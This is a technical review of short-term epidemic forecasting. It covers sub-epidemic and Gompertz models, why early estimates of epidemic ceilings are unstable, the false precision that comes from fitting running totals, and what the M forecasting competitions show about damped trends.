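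None of the single-wave curves can restart. As the total approaches the fitted ceiling K, the growth rate approaches zero, and nothing in the equation can raise it again. If the reported total passes K, the logistic equation gives a negative number of new cases, and the forecaster has to fit a new curve.

Congdon used a two-phase Richards model, which has one set of parameters before a switch date and another after it. The data determine the switch date, so the model can describe a second wave only once that wave has started.

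### The sub-epidemic model

Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019), in *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, dealt with restarts by treating an epidemic as the sum of several smaller, overlapping waves. These might occur in different towns, hospitals or social groups. Each wave i follows a generalised logistic curve:

Cᵢ′ = rAᵢ₋₁Cᵢ^p(1 − Cᵢ/Kᵢ), where Kᵢ = K₀e^(−q(i−1))

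The first wave has size K₀, and each later wave shrinks to e^(−q) times the size of the one before. Wave i begins when the previous wave passes a threshold number of cases, which changes the switch Aᵢ₋₁ from 0 to 1. Adding up n waves gives a final size of K₀(1 − e^(−qn))/(1 − e^(−q)).

Suppose K₀ is 1,000, q is 0.5 and the threshold is 200. The waves have 1,000, 607, 368, 223 and 135 cases. The last wave never reaches 200, so no further wave starts and the epidemic ends at about 2,330 cases. With a threshold of 400, it would end after three waves, at about 1,970 cases. If q is 0, all the waves are the same size and new ones keep starting unless the forecaster fixes their number. The model therefore still has a ceiling in most cases, but the ceiling depends on the number of waves as well as their size.

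Singapore's SARS outbreak in 2003 had two peaks, in mid-March and early April, which largely reflected transmission in different hospitals. Chowell and colleagues report that their model could forecast the second surge from earlier data, while the logistic and Richards curves could not. They also warn that different combinations of waves, such as a few large ones or many small ones, can add up to the same curve but give different forecasts. A forecaster may therefore have to restrict the parameters to plausible ranges.

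*An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* later extended the approach to COVID-19 in the United States. Even the newer versions, which can produce another wave, have no explicit mechanism for the changes in behaviour or control measures that cause one, as *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* acknowledges in its study of mpox.

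### Two ceilings from the same ten days

Two logistic curves can both start at 100 cases and have the same r of 0.2 per day but different ceilings, such as 10,000 and 100,000 cases. On day 10 they are at about 695 and 734 cases, a difference of only about 5%. By day 60 the second curve is about ten times as high as the first.

The two curves are even harder for a forecaster to distinguish than that 5% suggests, because r is also unknown. Lowering r from 0.2 to 0.1944 on the curve with the higher ceiling reduces its day-10 total to 695, and the two curves then never differ by more than five cases in the first ten days. A generalised-growth curve with p at about 0.968, which has no ceiling, stays within one case of the logistic curve with the lower ceiling.

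| Curve | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, r = 0.2, ceiling 10,000 | 267 | 695 | 3,555 | 8,030 | 9,994 |
| Logistic, r = 0.2, ceiling 100,000 | 271 | 734 | 5,182 | 28,766 | 99,390 |
| Logistic, r = 0.1944, ceiling 100,000 | 264 | 695 | about 4,660 | about 25,500 | about 99,100 |
| Generalised growth, p = 0.968, no ceiling | 268 | 695 | about 4,300 | about 24,000 | over 2.5 million |

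Daily counts don't distinguish the two curves either. On day 10, the lower logistic curve implies 119 new cases and the adjusted higher one implies 122, but chance alone typically moves a count of about 120 up or down by 11, even if every case is reported on time.

Liyanage and colleagues proved that an unlimited, error-free record of new cases determines every parameter of the generalised-growth, generalised logistic, Richards, generalised Richards and Gompertz models. They then added random errors, at levels they describe as 1% to 20%, to simulated outbreaks and still recovered the parameters almost exactly.

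That test supports early forecasts much less than it appears to, because the simulated outbreaks included the decline, which an early forecaster has not seen. The added errors also seem to have been tiny. In the mpox simulation with 20% error, the interval for a ceiling of 29,000 was only 28,998 to 29,002. Some thirty weekly counts with errors of 20% each could not produce an interval that narrow, but errors of 0.2 cases could, so the simulated data probably contained almost no noise.

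### How small errors become large ones

Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, explain why early estimates of the ceiling are so unstable. Three totals at equal intervals, y₁, y₂ and y₃, determine a logistic curve exactly. Its ceiling is

K = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)²/(y₂D), where D = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂

D measures how much growth slowed between the first interval and the second. If growth is exactly exponential, D is zero and there is no ceiling. Early in an epidemic, D is only slightly above zero, so dividing by it turns a small error in the latest total into a large error in K.

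The next table applies the formula to the logistic curve with a true ceiling of 10,000 and a peak on day 23. The three totals come from day 0, the forecast origin and the day halfway between them. Only the latest total contains an error.

| Error in latest total | Estimated ceiling on day 10 | On day 20 | On day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 7,300 | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
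| 1% too high | 15,600 | 10,400 | 10,100 |
| 2% too high | 34,700 | 10,800 | 10,300 |
| 3% too high | no logistic curve fits | 11,200 | 10,400 |

Overcounting the day-10 total by 1%, or seven cases, raises the estimated ceiling by more than half. Overcounting it by 21 cases leaves the curve with no ceiling. On day 30, after the peak, a 1% error changes the ceiling by slightly more than 1%.

Prasse and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which r is 0.5 and the curve peaks on day 15. On day 5, an error of one case in the latest total shifts the estimated ceiling by more than 10,000 cases. Because the total is then less than 1% of the ceiling, the percentage error grows by a smaller factor, roughly 290, but the estimate is still useless. They conclude that accurate long-term predictions are possible only after the peak in new infections. However, their formula shows that the magnification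 of the error shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, so the peak isn't a sharp boundary. In the table above, the estimates were already fairly good on day 20. A forecaster with noisier counts, or with errors in all three totals, would have to wait longer.

They also repeated a simulated forecast 1,000 times with random errors whose standard deviation was 0.1% of the population. The estimated ceilings varied widely and clustered around more than one value. The errors were small compared with the final size of 43% of the population, but larger than the total on the first day, so they distorted the earliest counts severely. But the simulation also assumed a constant rate of spread and an exactly logistic curve, which made forecasting easier than in a real epidemic.

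Tests on real data give similar results. Prasse and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa, before each wave peaked. All four curves matched the data they were fitted to, but their predictions held for only about four days and their ceilings were too low. Tightening lockdowns would normally make a forecast too high, so these errors were probably due more to expanding tests and to declines that were slower than a logistic curve allows. Curves fitted to the first half of each wave did better. Four waves are a small sample. The researchers also knew when each wave had ended, but this should have improved the forecasts, so it is unlikely to explain their failure.

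Forecasters can also use D as a rough warning, since they can calculate it from past data alone. In all four countries, errors in the estimated growth rate and inflection date were larger when D was smaller. The same was true of errors in the estimated ceiling, except in South Africa, where the relationship was weak. A simpler check is to plot cumulative cases on a logarithmic scale. While the plot follows a straight line, the data contain almost no information about where cases will level off.

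Congdon had the same problem with British data. He quotes another researcher's view that estimating K early is "practically impossible", and adds that the difficulty persists just after the peak. When he gave his statistical model almost no prior information about K, the calculation did not converge. He therefore started from the three-point formula and allowed K to be up to about seven times higher or lower. This gives the calculation a starting point, but if the data contain little information about K, the estimate will depend heavily on that starting range.

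### A bend without a peak

A bend on the logarithmic plot is necessary for a ceiling but does not guarantee one. In the model that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, which has nothing to do with the exponent in the growth models. The rate at which people leave includes both essential workers and those who break the rules. If β is the infection rate and μ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, the growth rate of active cases eventually settles at

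βp/(p + q) − μ

Their median estimates were 0.425 for β, 0.007 for p, 0.062 for q and 0.021 for μ, all per day. With these values, active cases double in under two days before confinement and every 31 days in the long run. The curve would appear to flatten dramatically on a chart, but the epidemic would keep growing until it ran short of susceptible people. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.007, active cases would eventually fall. The outcome therefore depends on whether 0.3% or 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day, which is hard to tell from a few weeks of case counts.

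That sensitivity explains why the model gave Spain only a 26% chance of reaching a peak. Even when fitted to noise-free simulated data from an epidemic that confinement would never have stopped, the model gave a 3% chance that it would. Castro and colleagues also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecasts. Logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so they cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Fitted to the same slowdown, they would predict a peak and leave out the possibility that confinement was too weak.

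Some forecasts remained uncertain even when the data included the peak. When Castro and colleagues refitted the model to data up to the Spanish peak on 18 April, the actual counts departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the estimated date when active cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October.

This is consistent with Prasse and colleagues. Under constant conditions, data from after the peak can give a precise estimate of how many cases a wave will produce. The end date is harder to predict because, when cases decline slowly, a slight change in the rate can move that date by weeks. Neither forecast is reliable if people or governments change what they do.

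*Epilocal* (Bonetti and Basellini, 2020), a program for monitoring COVID-19 in Italian provinces, accepts a logistic curve only if the whole 95% interval for the inflection date lies more than seven days before the latest count. Otherwise it uses another curve or reports that no adequate model exists. This sensible precaution prevents an early bend from being mistaken for a peak, provided that the interval is wide enough. But the program fits the logistic curve to cumulative cases as if each total had its own independent error, which makes intervals too narrow.

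### Why running totals give false precision

This effect is large even when the model is a straight line instead of an S-curve. Suppose an outbreak brings the same average number of cases every day, with independent random errors, and a forecaster fits a straight line through zero to the first ten running totals. The error in the day-10 total is the sum of all ten daily errors, nine of which are also in the day-9 total, so the errors in the two totals have a correlation of 0.95. Least squares assumes that the errors in the totals are independent, so it counts the same information repeatedly. As a result, its reported standard error for the daily average is about a sixth of the true one.

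This fault is one reason the 99% intervals contained the true value only about a quarter of the time. In the same simulations, King and colleagues found little bias in the average estimate of the reproduction number, so cumulative data can give a reasonable central forecast with a badly misleading range around it. They traced the false confidence to two other sources. Running totals look smooth, so the fitted model underestimates the noise in the reports. And when a curve has no randomness in its growth, every departure from it is counted as reporting error, although chance events in transmission also change the later course of an outbreak. A prediction interval from such a curve therefore widens too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead.

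The remedy is to fit new cases. A forecaster can still use a logistic, Gompertz or Richards curve by comparing each day's reported count with C(t) − C(t − 1), the number of new cases that the curve implies. Congdon used a variant that puts yesterday's reported total into the Richards equation and calculates today's expected count from it:

expected new cases = rCₜ₋₁[1 − (Cₜ₋₁/K)^a]

The model also needs an error distribution that allows for occasional large errors. Congdon tried three on British data, and the one that made extreme values most likely fitted best and also performed best on days held back from the fitting.

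King and colleagues also recommend making transmission itself random in the model. For Ebola in Sierra Leone, a random model fitted to new cases gave a much wider forecast range than a non-random model fitted to cumulative cases, and the range grew with the horizon. Random transmission also made a poor model easier to detect. Simulations from the fitted model varied more from week to week than the real counts in Guinea and Liberia, which suggests that the outbreaks did not spread in the simple way the model assumed.

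Before the peak, a curve with a very high ceiling fits the counts about as well as one that is about to flatten. A correctly calculated interval for the ceiling, K, will therefore often have no useful upper limit, even when the model is fitted to new cases.

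## Models that combine an S-curve with an adaptive trend

A forecaster who cannot determine an S-curve's ceiling can still use the curve by letting its parameters change as new counts arrive. The damped multiplicative trend, an exponential smoothing method, also works this way. The Cambridge economists Andrew Harvey and Paul Kattuman developed a similar model from S-curves.

### A damped trend is a Gompertz curve

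With a current level L, growth factor R and damping parameter φ, the damped multiplicative forecast for h days ahead is L × R^(φ + φ² + … + φ^h). The exponents form a geometric series that adds up to φ(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ). Let c stand for φ ln(R)/(1 − φ). Taking logarithms gives

ln F(h) = ln L + c − cφ^h

Only the last term depends on h. Undoing the logarithms gives

F(h) = K exp(−cφ^h), where K = L × R^(φ/(1 − φ))

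In *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, Ashby, Harvey and colleagues (2026) write the Gompertz curve as M exp(γ₀e^(γt)), where M is the ceiling and γ₀ and γ are negative. The two formulas are the same when M = K, γ₀ = −c and e^γ = φ. At h = 0 the curve equals the current level, L. This equivalence follows from the algebra of the two published formulas, not from data, and holds whenever R is above 1 and φ is between 0 and 1.

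In the earlier example, where the level is 1,000, R is 1.2 and φ is 0.9, c is 1.64. The formula gives the same forecasts as before, with 2,912 cases after ten days and a ceiling of 1,000 × 1.2⁹, or 5,160.

The formula also shows that forecast new cases peak when cφ^h = 1, which in this example is 4.7 days ahead. If c is below 1, the forecast has no peak ahead. With φ at 0.8, c is 0.73, so new cases are forecast to fall from the first day even though the outbreak is still growing by 20% a day. Gardner notes that different values of φ can make the near-term forecast curve upwards, run almost straight or curve downwards. A forecaster who picks φ for general caution is therefore also choosing whether the forecast treats the peak as already past.

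The two families still differ in how long a ceiling lasts. In exponential smoothing, the ceiling, K, depends on the latest level and growth factor. If tomorrow's total is 1,178, as forecast, the ceiling stays at 5,160. If it is 1,210, and the smoothing parameters are 0.8 for the level and 0.5 for the trend, the ceiling rises to about 5,800. A forecaster can also refit a fixed Gompertz curve every day, but each fit has a single ceiling for the whole series, so counts from the first week still influence it. Smoothing gives those counts less and less weight, so its ceiling adapts faster, but it isn't based on better information.

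### The dynamic Gompertz model

The damped trend re-estimates the level and growth factor but keeps φ fixed. Harvey and Kattuman, in *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* (2020), let the rate of slowing change as well. They model the daily growth rate of cumulative cases:

gₜ = yₜ/Yₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the number of new cases on day t and Yₜ₋₁ is the previous day's total.

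Along a Gompertz curve this rate falls by the same percentage every day, so its logarithm follows a straight downward line. The dynamic Gompertz model allows the line to bend:

ln gₜ = δₜ + εₜ

δₜ = δₜ₋₁ + γₜ₋₁

γₜ = γₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

The level δ is the underlying log growth rate, and the slope γ is its daily change (γ no longer means a smoothing parameter). The error εₜ is noise in one day's count, while ζₜ is a small, lasting random change in the slope. The ratio of their variances, q = var(ζ)/var(ε), controls how quickly the slope can change. If q is zero, the slope is constant and the model is a fixed Gompertz curve.

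The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating unobserved quantities, updates the level and slope each day. It adds the slope to yesterday's level to predict today's log growth rate, then corrects the level and slope, each by a share of the prediction error. These shares are large at first, when the estimates are uncertain, then shrink and level off.

Once the shares of the error used to correct the level and slope have settled to constants, the filter is Holt's method applied to the log growth rate instead of the case count, with one restriction. If the level moves by a share α of the error, the slope must move by a share α²/(2 − α), so q determines both. The usual setting, q = 0.005, gives shares of about 0.31 for the level and 0.058 for the slope. According to *A farewell to R* (Harvey and Kattuman, 2021), the resulting slope gives positive weight to the latest four daily log growth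 rates and negative weight to the seventeen before them, in effect comparing the two periods.

Estimates of q usually fall between 0.001 and 0.01. Higher values make the forecasts respond faster to a change in policy but also make them less stable. For COVID-19 data, Ashby and colleagues set q from experience, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate from a short series. They usually also include a day-of-the-week pattern, which adds six unknowns.

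### From the slope to a forecast

To forecast, the model extends the latest straight line. The growth rate ℓ days ahead is exp(δ + γℓ), and each day's total is the previous total multiplied by one plus that rate. New cases are the growth rate times the previous total, so they grow at approximately g + γ a day. They peak when the two cancel out, which happens after

ln(−γ/g)/γ days

provided that γ lies between −g and zero. If γ is below −g, new cases are already falling.

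The next table starts with 1,000 cases and a growth rate of 20%.

| Daily change in the growth rate | Total in 10 days | Total in 30 days | Ceiling | Peak in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 3,015 | 5,181 | about 5,590 | in 6 days |
| Falls by 2% | 5,199 | about 63,100 | about 11.5 million | in about 113 days |
| No change | 6,192 | about 237,400 | none | none |
| Rises by 2% | 7,505 | about 1.46 million | none | none |

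The first row is close to the damped multiplicative forecast with φ = 0.9. They differ slightly because the growth rate shrinks by 10% a day in the first row, while the logarithm of the growth factor shrinks by 10% a day in the damped trend.

The sign of the slope therefore determines the shape of the forecast. If the slope is negative, the forecast converges to a ceiling, even while new cases are still rising. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is positive, growth is faster than exponential. Because the slope is estimated from the data, the model can produce any of these forecasts, whereas a fixed S-curve can produce only the first and an undamped multiplicative trend only the second.

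But the slope estimate is often imprecise. Harvey and Kattuman fitted the model to four months of daily cases in Florida, up to 19 July 2020, and estimated g at 0.034 and the slope γ at −0.031. The formula puts the peak three days later, and by 12 August new cases were indeed falling by about 2% a day. However, the slope's standard deviation was 0.027. Raising the slope by one standard deviation, to −0.004, moves the peak to about 535 days ahead, while lowering it by the same amount puts the peak in the past. A predicted peak date is therefore unreliable when the slope is this close to zero, although a ten-day forecast is much less sensitive to the slope.

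The direction of the epidemic also quickly becomes less certain at longer forecast horizons. On 18 January 2021, new cases in England were falling by about 5% a day. In *Tracking the mutant*, Harvey, Kattuman and Thamotheram estimated a 0.8% chance that cases were really growing that day and a 10% chance that they would be growing two weeks later.

### The first weeks of a series

Harvey and Kattuman say that any modelling is very difficult at the start of an epidemic because there is so little data. They suggest setting the initial slope to zero, since early growth is usually close to exponential, and basing the initial growth rate on what is known about the disease's reproduction number. This amounts to starting with an undamped multiplicative trend and waiting for evidence of a slowdown.

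Growth in a running total appears to slow soon after counting begins, even if new cases keep growing by 20% a day. In that case, the slope between the tenth and eleventh days is −0.039, and the peak formula predicts a peak 46 days later. The slope is steeper on earlier days, so an estimate that averages over them would probably put the peak sooner. The effect fades as the series lengthens, but a negative slope from ten or fifteen counts is weak evidence of convergence.

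### Starting again when a new wave begins

In a second wave, the running total distorts the slope in the other direction. If the first wave left 100,000 cases and daily new cases now start at 100 and grow by 10% a day, the total barely changes at first, so its growth rate rises by almost 10% a day. The slope turns positive, and the forecast eventually grows faster than exponentially, although new cases are growing only exponentially.

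Ashby and colleagues deal with this by restarting the model, which they call reinitialisation. They set the running total back to zero near the start of the new wave, raise the level to allow for the smaller total, and set the slope to zero. They keep the earlier estimates of how noisy the counts are and how uncertain the level and slope were, because the new wave has too few observations to re-estimate them.

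The restart rule triggers a warning when the estimated slope is more than two standard deviations above zero. The forecaster then backdates the restart to the day the slope first turned positive. Ashby and colleagues found that estimates using only the data up to each day often triggered the rule too early. They prefer smoothed estimates, which revise each day's slope using later counts.

A forecaster working in real time has no later counts to help estimate the latest slope. For the third COVID-19 wave in Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg, Ashby and colleagues report a trigger on 1 May 2021 and a restart date of 21 April, using data up to 25 June. When they fitted the model to data ending on 3 May, the latest slope was 0.060 with a standard error of 0.033, or 1.8 standard errors above zero, so a forecaster at that time would not yet have received the warning.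 Ashby and colleagues describe the threshold as a rule of thumb and say that the restart date comes from one episode studied afterwards.

Restarting also brings back much of the assumption that the flexible slope had relaxed. Ashby and colleagues write that for forecasting "a peak must be in prospect", even if it is some way off, and that restarting enforces the downward line of the Gompertz curve. Part of that downward line is arithmetic, because the growth rate of a total restarted from zero falls as it does at the start of an epidemic.

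The restored assumption is weaker than a fixed ceiling because it does not specify how large the wave will be, and it allows the slope to turn positive again. But a forecaster who restarts the model whenever the slope is clearly positive will never predict accelerating growth for long. That is reasonable over a whole wave, because growth has to end, but it is harder to defend in a two-week forecast made when the counts show no slowdown.

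### How well the forecasts did

The only published comparison of forecasts with and without a restart is for Gauteng on 25 June 2021. The forecast errors are for daily new cases, not cumulative totals.

| Forecast period | MAPE without restart | MAPE with restart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 14 days | 41.9% | 20.2% |

Halving the error is a large improvement, but the forecast began 65 days after the restart date, when the peak was already close. The assumption of a coming peak was therefore about to prove correct. The test does not show whether restarting helps in the first weeks of a wave, when forecasters would most want it to.

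An earlier forecast for the same province, based on data up to 19 April, had an average error of 13.9% over the first week and 27% over two weeks. Most of the increase came from 27 April, a public holiday when reported cases were unusually low. The published averages imply an error of roughly 200% for that day. Over the next six days, the average error was 12.8%.

England in January 2021 was much harder to forecast. A more transmissible variant was spreading, and the government imposed a lockdown on 5 January. Harvey and colleagues made forecasts from six weekly origins, using case counts both by publication date and by test date.

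| Forecast origin | 7-day MAPE, by publication date | 14-day MAPE, by publication date | 14-day MAPE, by test date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December | 3.7% | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| 4 January | 47.7% | 119.1% | 102.1% |
| 11 January | 21.7% | 36.1% | 16.1% |
| 18 January | 11.7% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| 25 January | 17.5% | 24.8% | 6.0% |
| 1 February | 5.1% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The forecast from the day before the lockdown was more than 100% too high on average. It made no allowance for the new restrictions and predicted that new cases would grow by 5.5% a day at the start and 6.8% a day two weeks later. This rising growth rate means the slope was positive, and in *A farewell to R* Harvey and Kattuman advise against using the formula to predict growth rates when it is. But holding growth at 5.5% would have lowered the forecast for the fourteenth day by less than a tenth, so most of the error came from the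 sudden turn in the epidemic.

Within two weeks the slope had adapted and the errors were much smaller. A flexible trend can adapt to a policy change only after the change affects the case counts. The tests lack a simple benchmark, so they do not show whether a plain damped trend would have adapted as fast.

There is less evidence for Germany. A summary by the Cambridge Faculty of Economics shows forecasts of new German cases from data up to 31 March 2020 and describes the model as able to forecast well before the peak, but it gives no error figures. A later German example is a local outbreak at a meat-processing plant in June 2020. The model's estimate of the reproduction number rose less sharply than one based on a four-day average, and no national wave followed. The example illustrates how the filter handles a few days of unusual case counts, but it tests tracking rather than forecasting.

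### The 2026 version of the software

The model is available in the R package tsgc. Ashby and colleagues documented version 2.0.0 in August 2026, and Ashby, Kattuman and colleagues (2026) released it on 1 September. It handles monthly, quarterly and annual data as well as daily counts. The main addition for epidemics is the option to forecast a series with the help of another that moves earlier, such as using cases to forecast hospital admissions.

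The idea goes back to Harvey's *Time series modeling of epidemics*, which used daily deaths in Italy and the UK. The new version shifts the earlier series by a chosen number of days, then treats it and the target series as two noisy measurements of the same underlying log growth rate. The earlier series can also have its own deviation from that rate.

A second new tool compares models by moving the forecast origin forward and refitting them at each step. Ashby and colleagues demonstrate it on the UK's first wave, with Italian cases as the earlier series. These series are as short as those available to forecasters early in an epidemic. The table gives symmetric MAPE scores for five-day forecasts of new cases. This measure divides each error by the sum of the forecast and the actual value, so for small errors it is about half the ordinary percentage error.

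| Model | After 31 days | After 36 days | After 46 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gompertz (q = 0) | 11.4 | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic Gompertz (q = 0.005) | 5.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Dynamic Gompertz without weekday effects | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Italian cases, 16 days earlier | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Ashby and colleagues label the first model a naive forecast of the last value, but their code runs the Gompertz model with q set to zero, which by their own definition makes the trend a fixed Gompertz curve. On that reading, the table directly compares a fixed S-curve with an adaptive one, and the adaptive one did better at all three forecast origins. This result is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers one wave in one country and uses final data rather than the figures available at the time.

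Adding Italian cases reduced the error further. The 16-day lead was chosen using the first two origins, so only the last column is a fair test of it. The results also depend heavily on the lead. A 14-day lead, which the timing of the two countries' first waves had suggested, scored 31.6 at the first origin and 4.5 at the second. The method also requires data from a place that the epidemic reached earlier, so the first country to have an outbreak can't use it.

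The new documentation also describes uncertainty more cautiously. In the 2024 edition, Ashby, Harvey and colleagues called the ranges around their forecasts "forecast intervals" and said in a footnote that these were not proper prediction intervals. The 2026 edition calls the ranges "forecast bands" and puts the warning in the main text. The bands reflect uncertainty about the underlying growth rate and are not calibrated to contain a stated share of future counts.

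## What general forecasting competitions show about trends in short series

Petropoulos and Makridakis chose exponential smoothing for COVID-19 partly because it had done well in forecasting competitions and suits short series. The best-known of these competitions are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis organised. Their results support exponential smoothing, but mostly versions with a weaker trend than the one in ETS(M,M,N).

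### How the M competitions work

Organisers of forecasting competitions collect many real series, hold back the last few observations of each, and score competitors on how well they forecast those observations from the rest. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes M1, in which seven experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 series. M3 (2000) had 3,003 series, and M4 (2018) had 100,000.

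The yearly series are most like early epidemic data, because many are short and none has a seasonal pattern. Entrants in all three competitions had to forecast the next six years.

| Competition | Yearly series | Observations available to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 181 | 9 to 52 |
| M3 | 645 | 14 to 41 |
| M4 | 23,000 | 13 to 835 |

The M3 organisers set a minimum series length to make sure that competitors had enough data, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) report in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that a typical yearly series in M4 had about 28 observations. That is nearly three times as many as Petropoulos and Makridakis had for their first forecast.

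M4 also included 4,227 daily series, but these are a worse match for short epidemic series. Even the shortest had 93 observations, and Castle and colleagues describe them as largely financial. With financial data, it is very hard to beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

M1 used several measures of error, including the MAPE. M3 and M4 used the symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The version in the tsgc software divides by their sum, so its scores are half as large. The symmetric MAPE gives a lower score to a forecast that is too high than to one that is too low by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. The first COVID-19 forecast, which was 388% too high, would have scored 132%.

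M4 added the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For yearly data, it divides the average forecast error by the average change from one year to the next in the data given to competitors. A score of 3 means the forecasts missed by an average of three times the average yearly change.

The size of these competitions can make their results look more certain than they are. Makridakis and colleagues filled quotas for different types of series instead of drawing a random sample. They also left a few series out of the averages because their MAPE was above 1,000%. Excluding them hides the kind of failure an explosive trend would cause. The official scores use only one forecast origin per series. When Castle and colleagues moved the origin, some methods changed rank, and the scores varied about as much for M4's 23,000 yearly series as for M3's 645.

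### Damping against a straight line

Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped additive trend on all 1,001 M1 series. They compared Holt's straight-line method with a version that damped the trend when damping fitted the past data better. The table shows the average percentage errors.

| Steps ahead | Damping allowed | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
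| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 |
| All horizons | 16.2 | 18.1 |

Damping made little difference one or two steps ahead, but its advantage generally grew with the horizon. Forecasts for the yearly series stop at six steps, though, and beyond eight steps all the series are monthly.

The median errors were much closer, at 8.4% with damping and 8.8% without, and at six steps ahead the straight line was slightly better. Damping therefore helped mainly by preventing some very bad forecasts. That still matters to an epidemic forecaster, who has only one series and cannot average out a very bad forecast over many others.

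Gardner and McKenzie broke down the results by type of data only for a subset of 111 series, 20 of which were yearly. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend, and the fitting procedure chose damping for only about four of them, so the two methods were about equally accurate on these series. The quarterly and monthly series had more erratic trends, and the procedure chose damping for more than 70% of them.

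Twenty series are too few to show that yearly data rarely need damping. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, later fitted the same method to all 645 yearly M3 series and got a damped trend in about 71% of them. They took the starting values from a straight line fitted to the first five observations. When they fitted the line to the whole series instead, the share fell to 57%, still far above a fifth.

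With starting values from the first five observations, the fitted model never updated the trend in 45% of the yearly series. The trend was set at the beginning and then faded. Gardner and McKenzie illustrate this with a series that rises early and then flattens over 14 years. An epidemic wave can look similar, but its early growth is much faster, and a forecaster often has to publish before any flattening appears.

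Damping every trend regardless of the data can also cause large errors. M1 included FORSYS, a commercial system that damped the trend in every series, and more strongly when the data were noisy. It generally had the best median errors but a poor mean, because a few of its errors were extremely large. When a series had a strong trend, FORSYS's long-range forecasts were far too low. Damping an epidemic's trend by habit risks the same underestimates in the early weeks.

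### Yearly results in M3 and M4

The next table gives average errors for the yearly series. The M3 scores for the damped trend and automatic ETS are from Gardner, and the M3 score for Theta is from Castle and colleagues. The other scores are from the official results.

| Method | M3, symmetric MAPE | M4, symmetric MAPE | M4, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 17.9 | 16.3 | 3.97 |
| Simple smoothing | 17.8 | 16.4 | 3.98 |
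| Holt (straight line) | 19.3 | 16.4 | 3.55 |
| Damped additive | 17.2 | 15.2 | 3.38 |
| Automatic ETS | 18.5 | 15.4 | 3.44 |
| Theta | 17.0 | 14.6 | 3.38 |

In M3, Holt's method, which extends the trend in a straight line, did worse than repeating the last value, which ignores the trend. In M4, the two tied on symmetric MAPE, but Holt's method was about 11% better on MASE. The damped trend method beat both in each competition and on both measures. These results come from 645 series in M3 and 23,000 in M4, so they are much stronger evidence about short series than the results from the 20 series in M1.

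The Theta method did slightly better still, except on MASE in M4, where it tied with the damped trend. It fits a straight line to the whole series, estimates the current level by simple exponential smoothing, and adds half the line's slope for each step ahead. If the level is 1,000 and the slope is 200 a year, the forecast is 1,100 for next year and 2,000 for ten years ahead.

A Theta forecast therefore never levels off. Its success is evidence for weakening the trend rather than for making it level off, and the same is partly true of the success of damped trends. Over six years, a damped trend and a straight line with half the slope can give almost the same forecasts. Only the damped trend has a ceiling, but these scores can't show whether that ceiling was right because the forecasts are so similar.

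Automatic ETS, which fits several models to each series and selects one with an information criterion, did worse than damping every trend. In M3, its error was higher in each of the six forecast years, at 9.3% compared with 8.0% in the first and 25.8% compared with 24.0% in the last. Its error was also higher on the full M1 collection, at 17.6% compared with 16.2%. The 24 models available to this version of ETS included some with undamped multiplicative trends. Gardner suggested damping those trends as well and dropping the less reliable models. His comparison doesn't show how often ETS selected an undamped multiplicative trend, so these trends may not be the main reason it did worse.

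More elaborate selection rules had mixed results. Gardner reports that on 126 yearly series from M1, applying a damped trend to every series was more accurate at every horizon than two systems that used rules to choose or combine forecasts. A later version of one system was slightly more accurate than the damped trend on the yearly M3 series. A damped trend is therefore a good default for a short series of unknown type, but not always the best choice.

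The gaps between the leading methods are often small. Hyndman reran the M3 comparison for all 3,003 series and got a symmetric MAPE of 12.8% for Theta and 13.1% for automatic ETS. Averaging the forecasts of ETS and an automatic autoregressive method did as well as Theta. The commercial program ForecastX was slightly more accurate than Theta on ordinary MAPE, so the ranking of methods can depend on the error measure.

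Recent tests still favour Theta on yearly data. *Benchmark Results* (December 2025), part of the documentation for the temporalcv software package, compared nine models on samples of M4 data. An automatic version of Theta did best on 1,000 yearly series, while automatic ETS did best on quarterly, monthly and weekly data. Moudiki (2025) replaced the straight line in Theta with other kinds of regression and tested the new versions on series from M1 and M3 and all the yearly series in M4. He describes them as highly competitive with the original, especially on the M4 data, but he had a stake in the result because he developed the method. Neither study tested multiplicative trends separately.

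### The evidence on multiplicative trends

The claim that exponential smoothing did well in competitions is true of the damped additive trend, partly true of automatic ETS, and false of Holt's method in M3. It is untested for ETS(M,M,N), the model that Petropoulos and Makridakis used. That model has an undamped multiplicative trend, and no competitor in M3 or M4 applied such a trend to every series.

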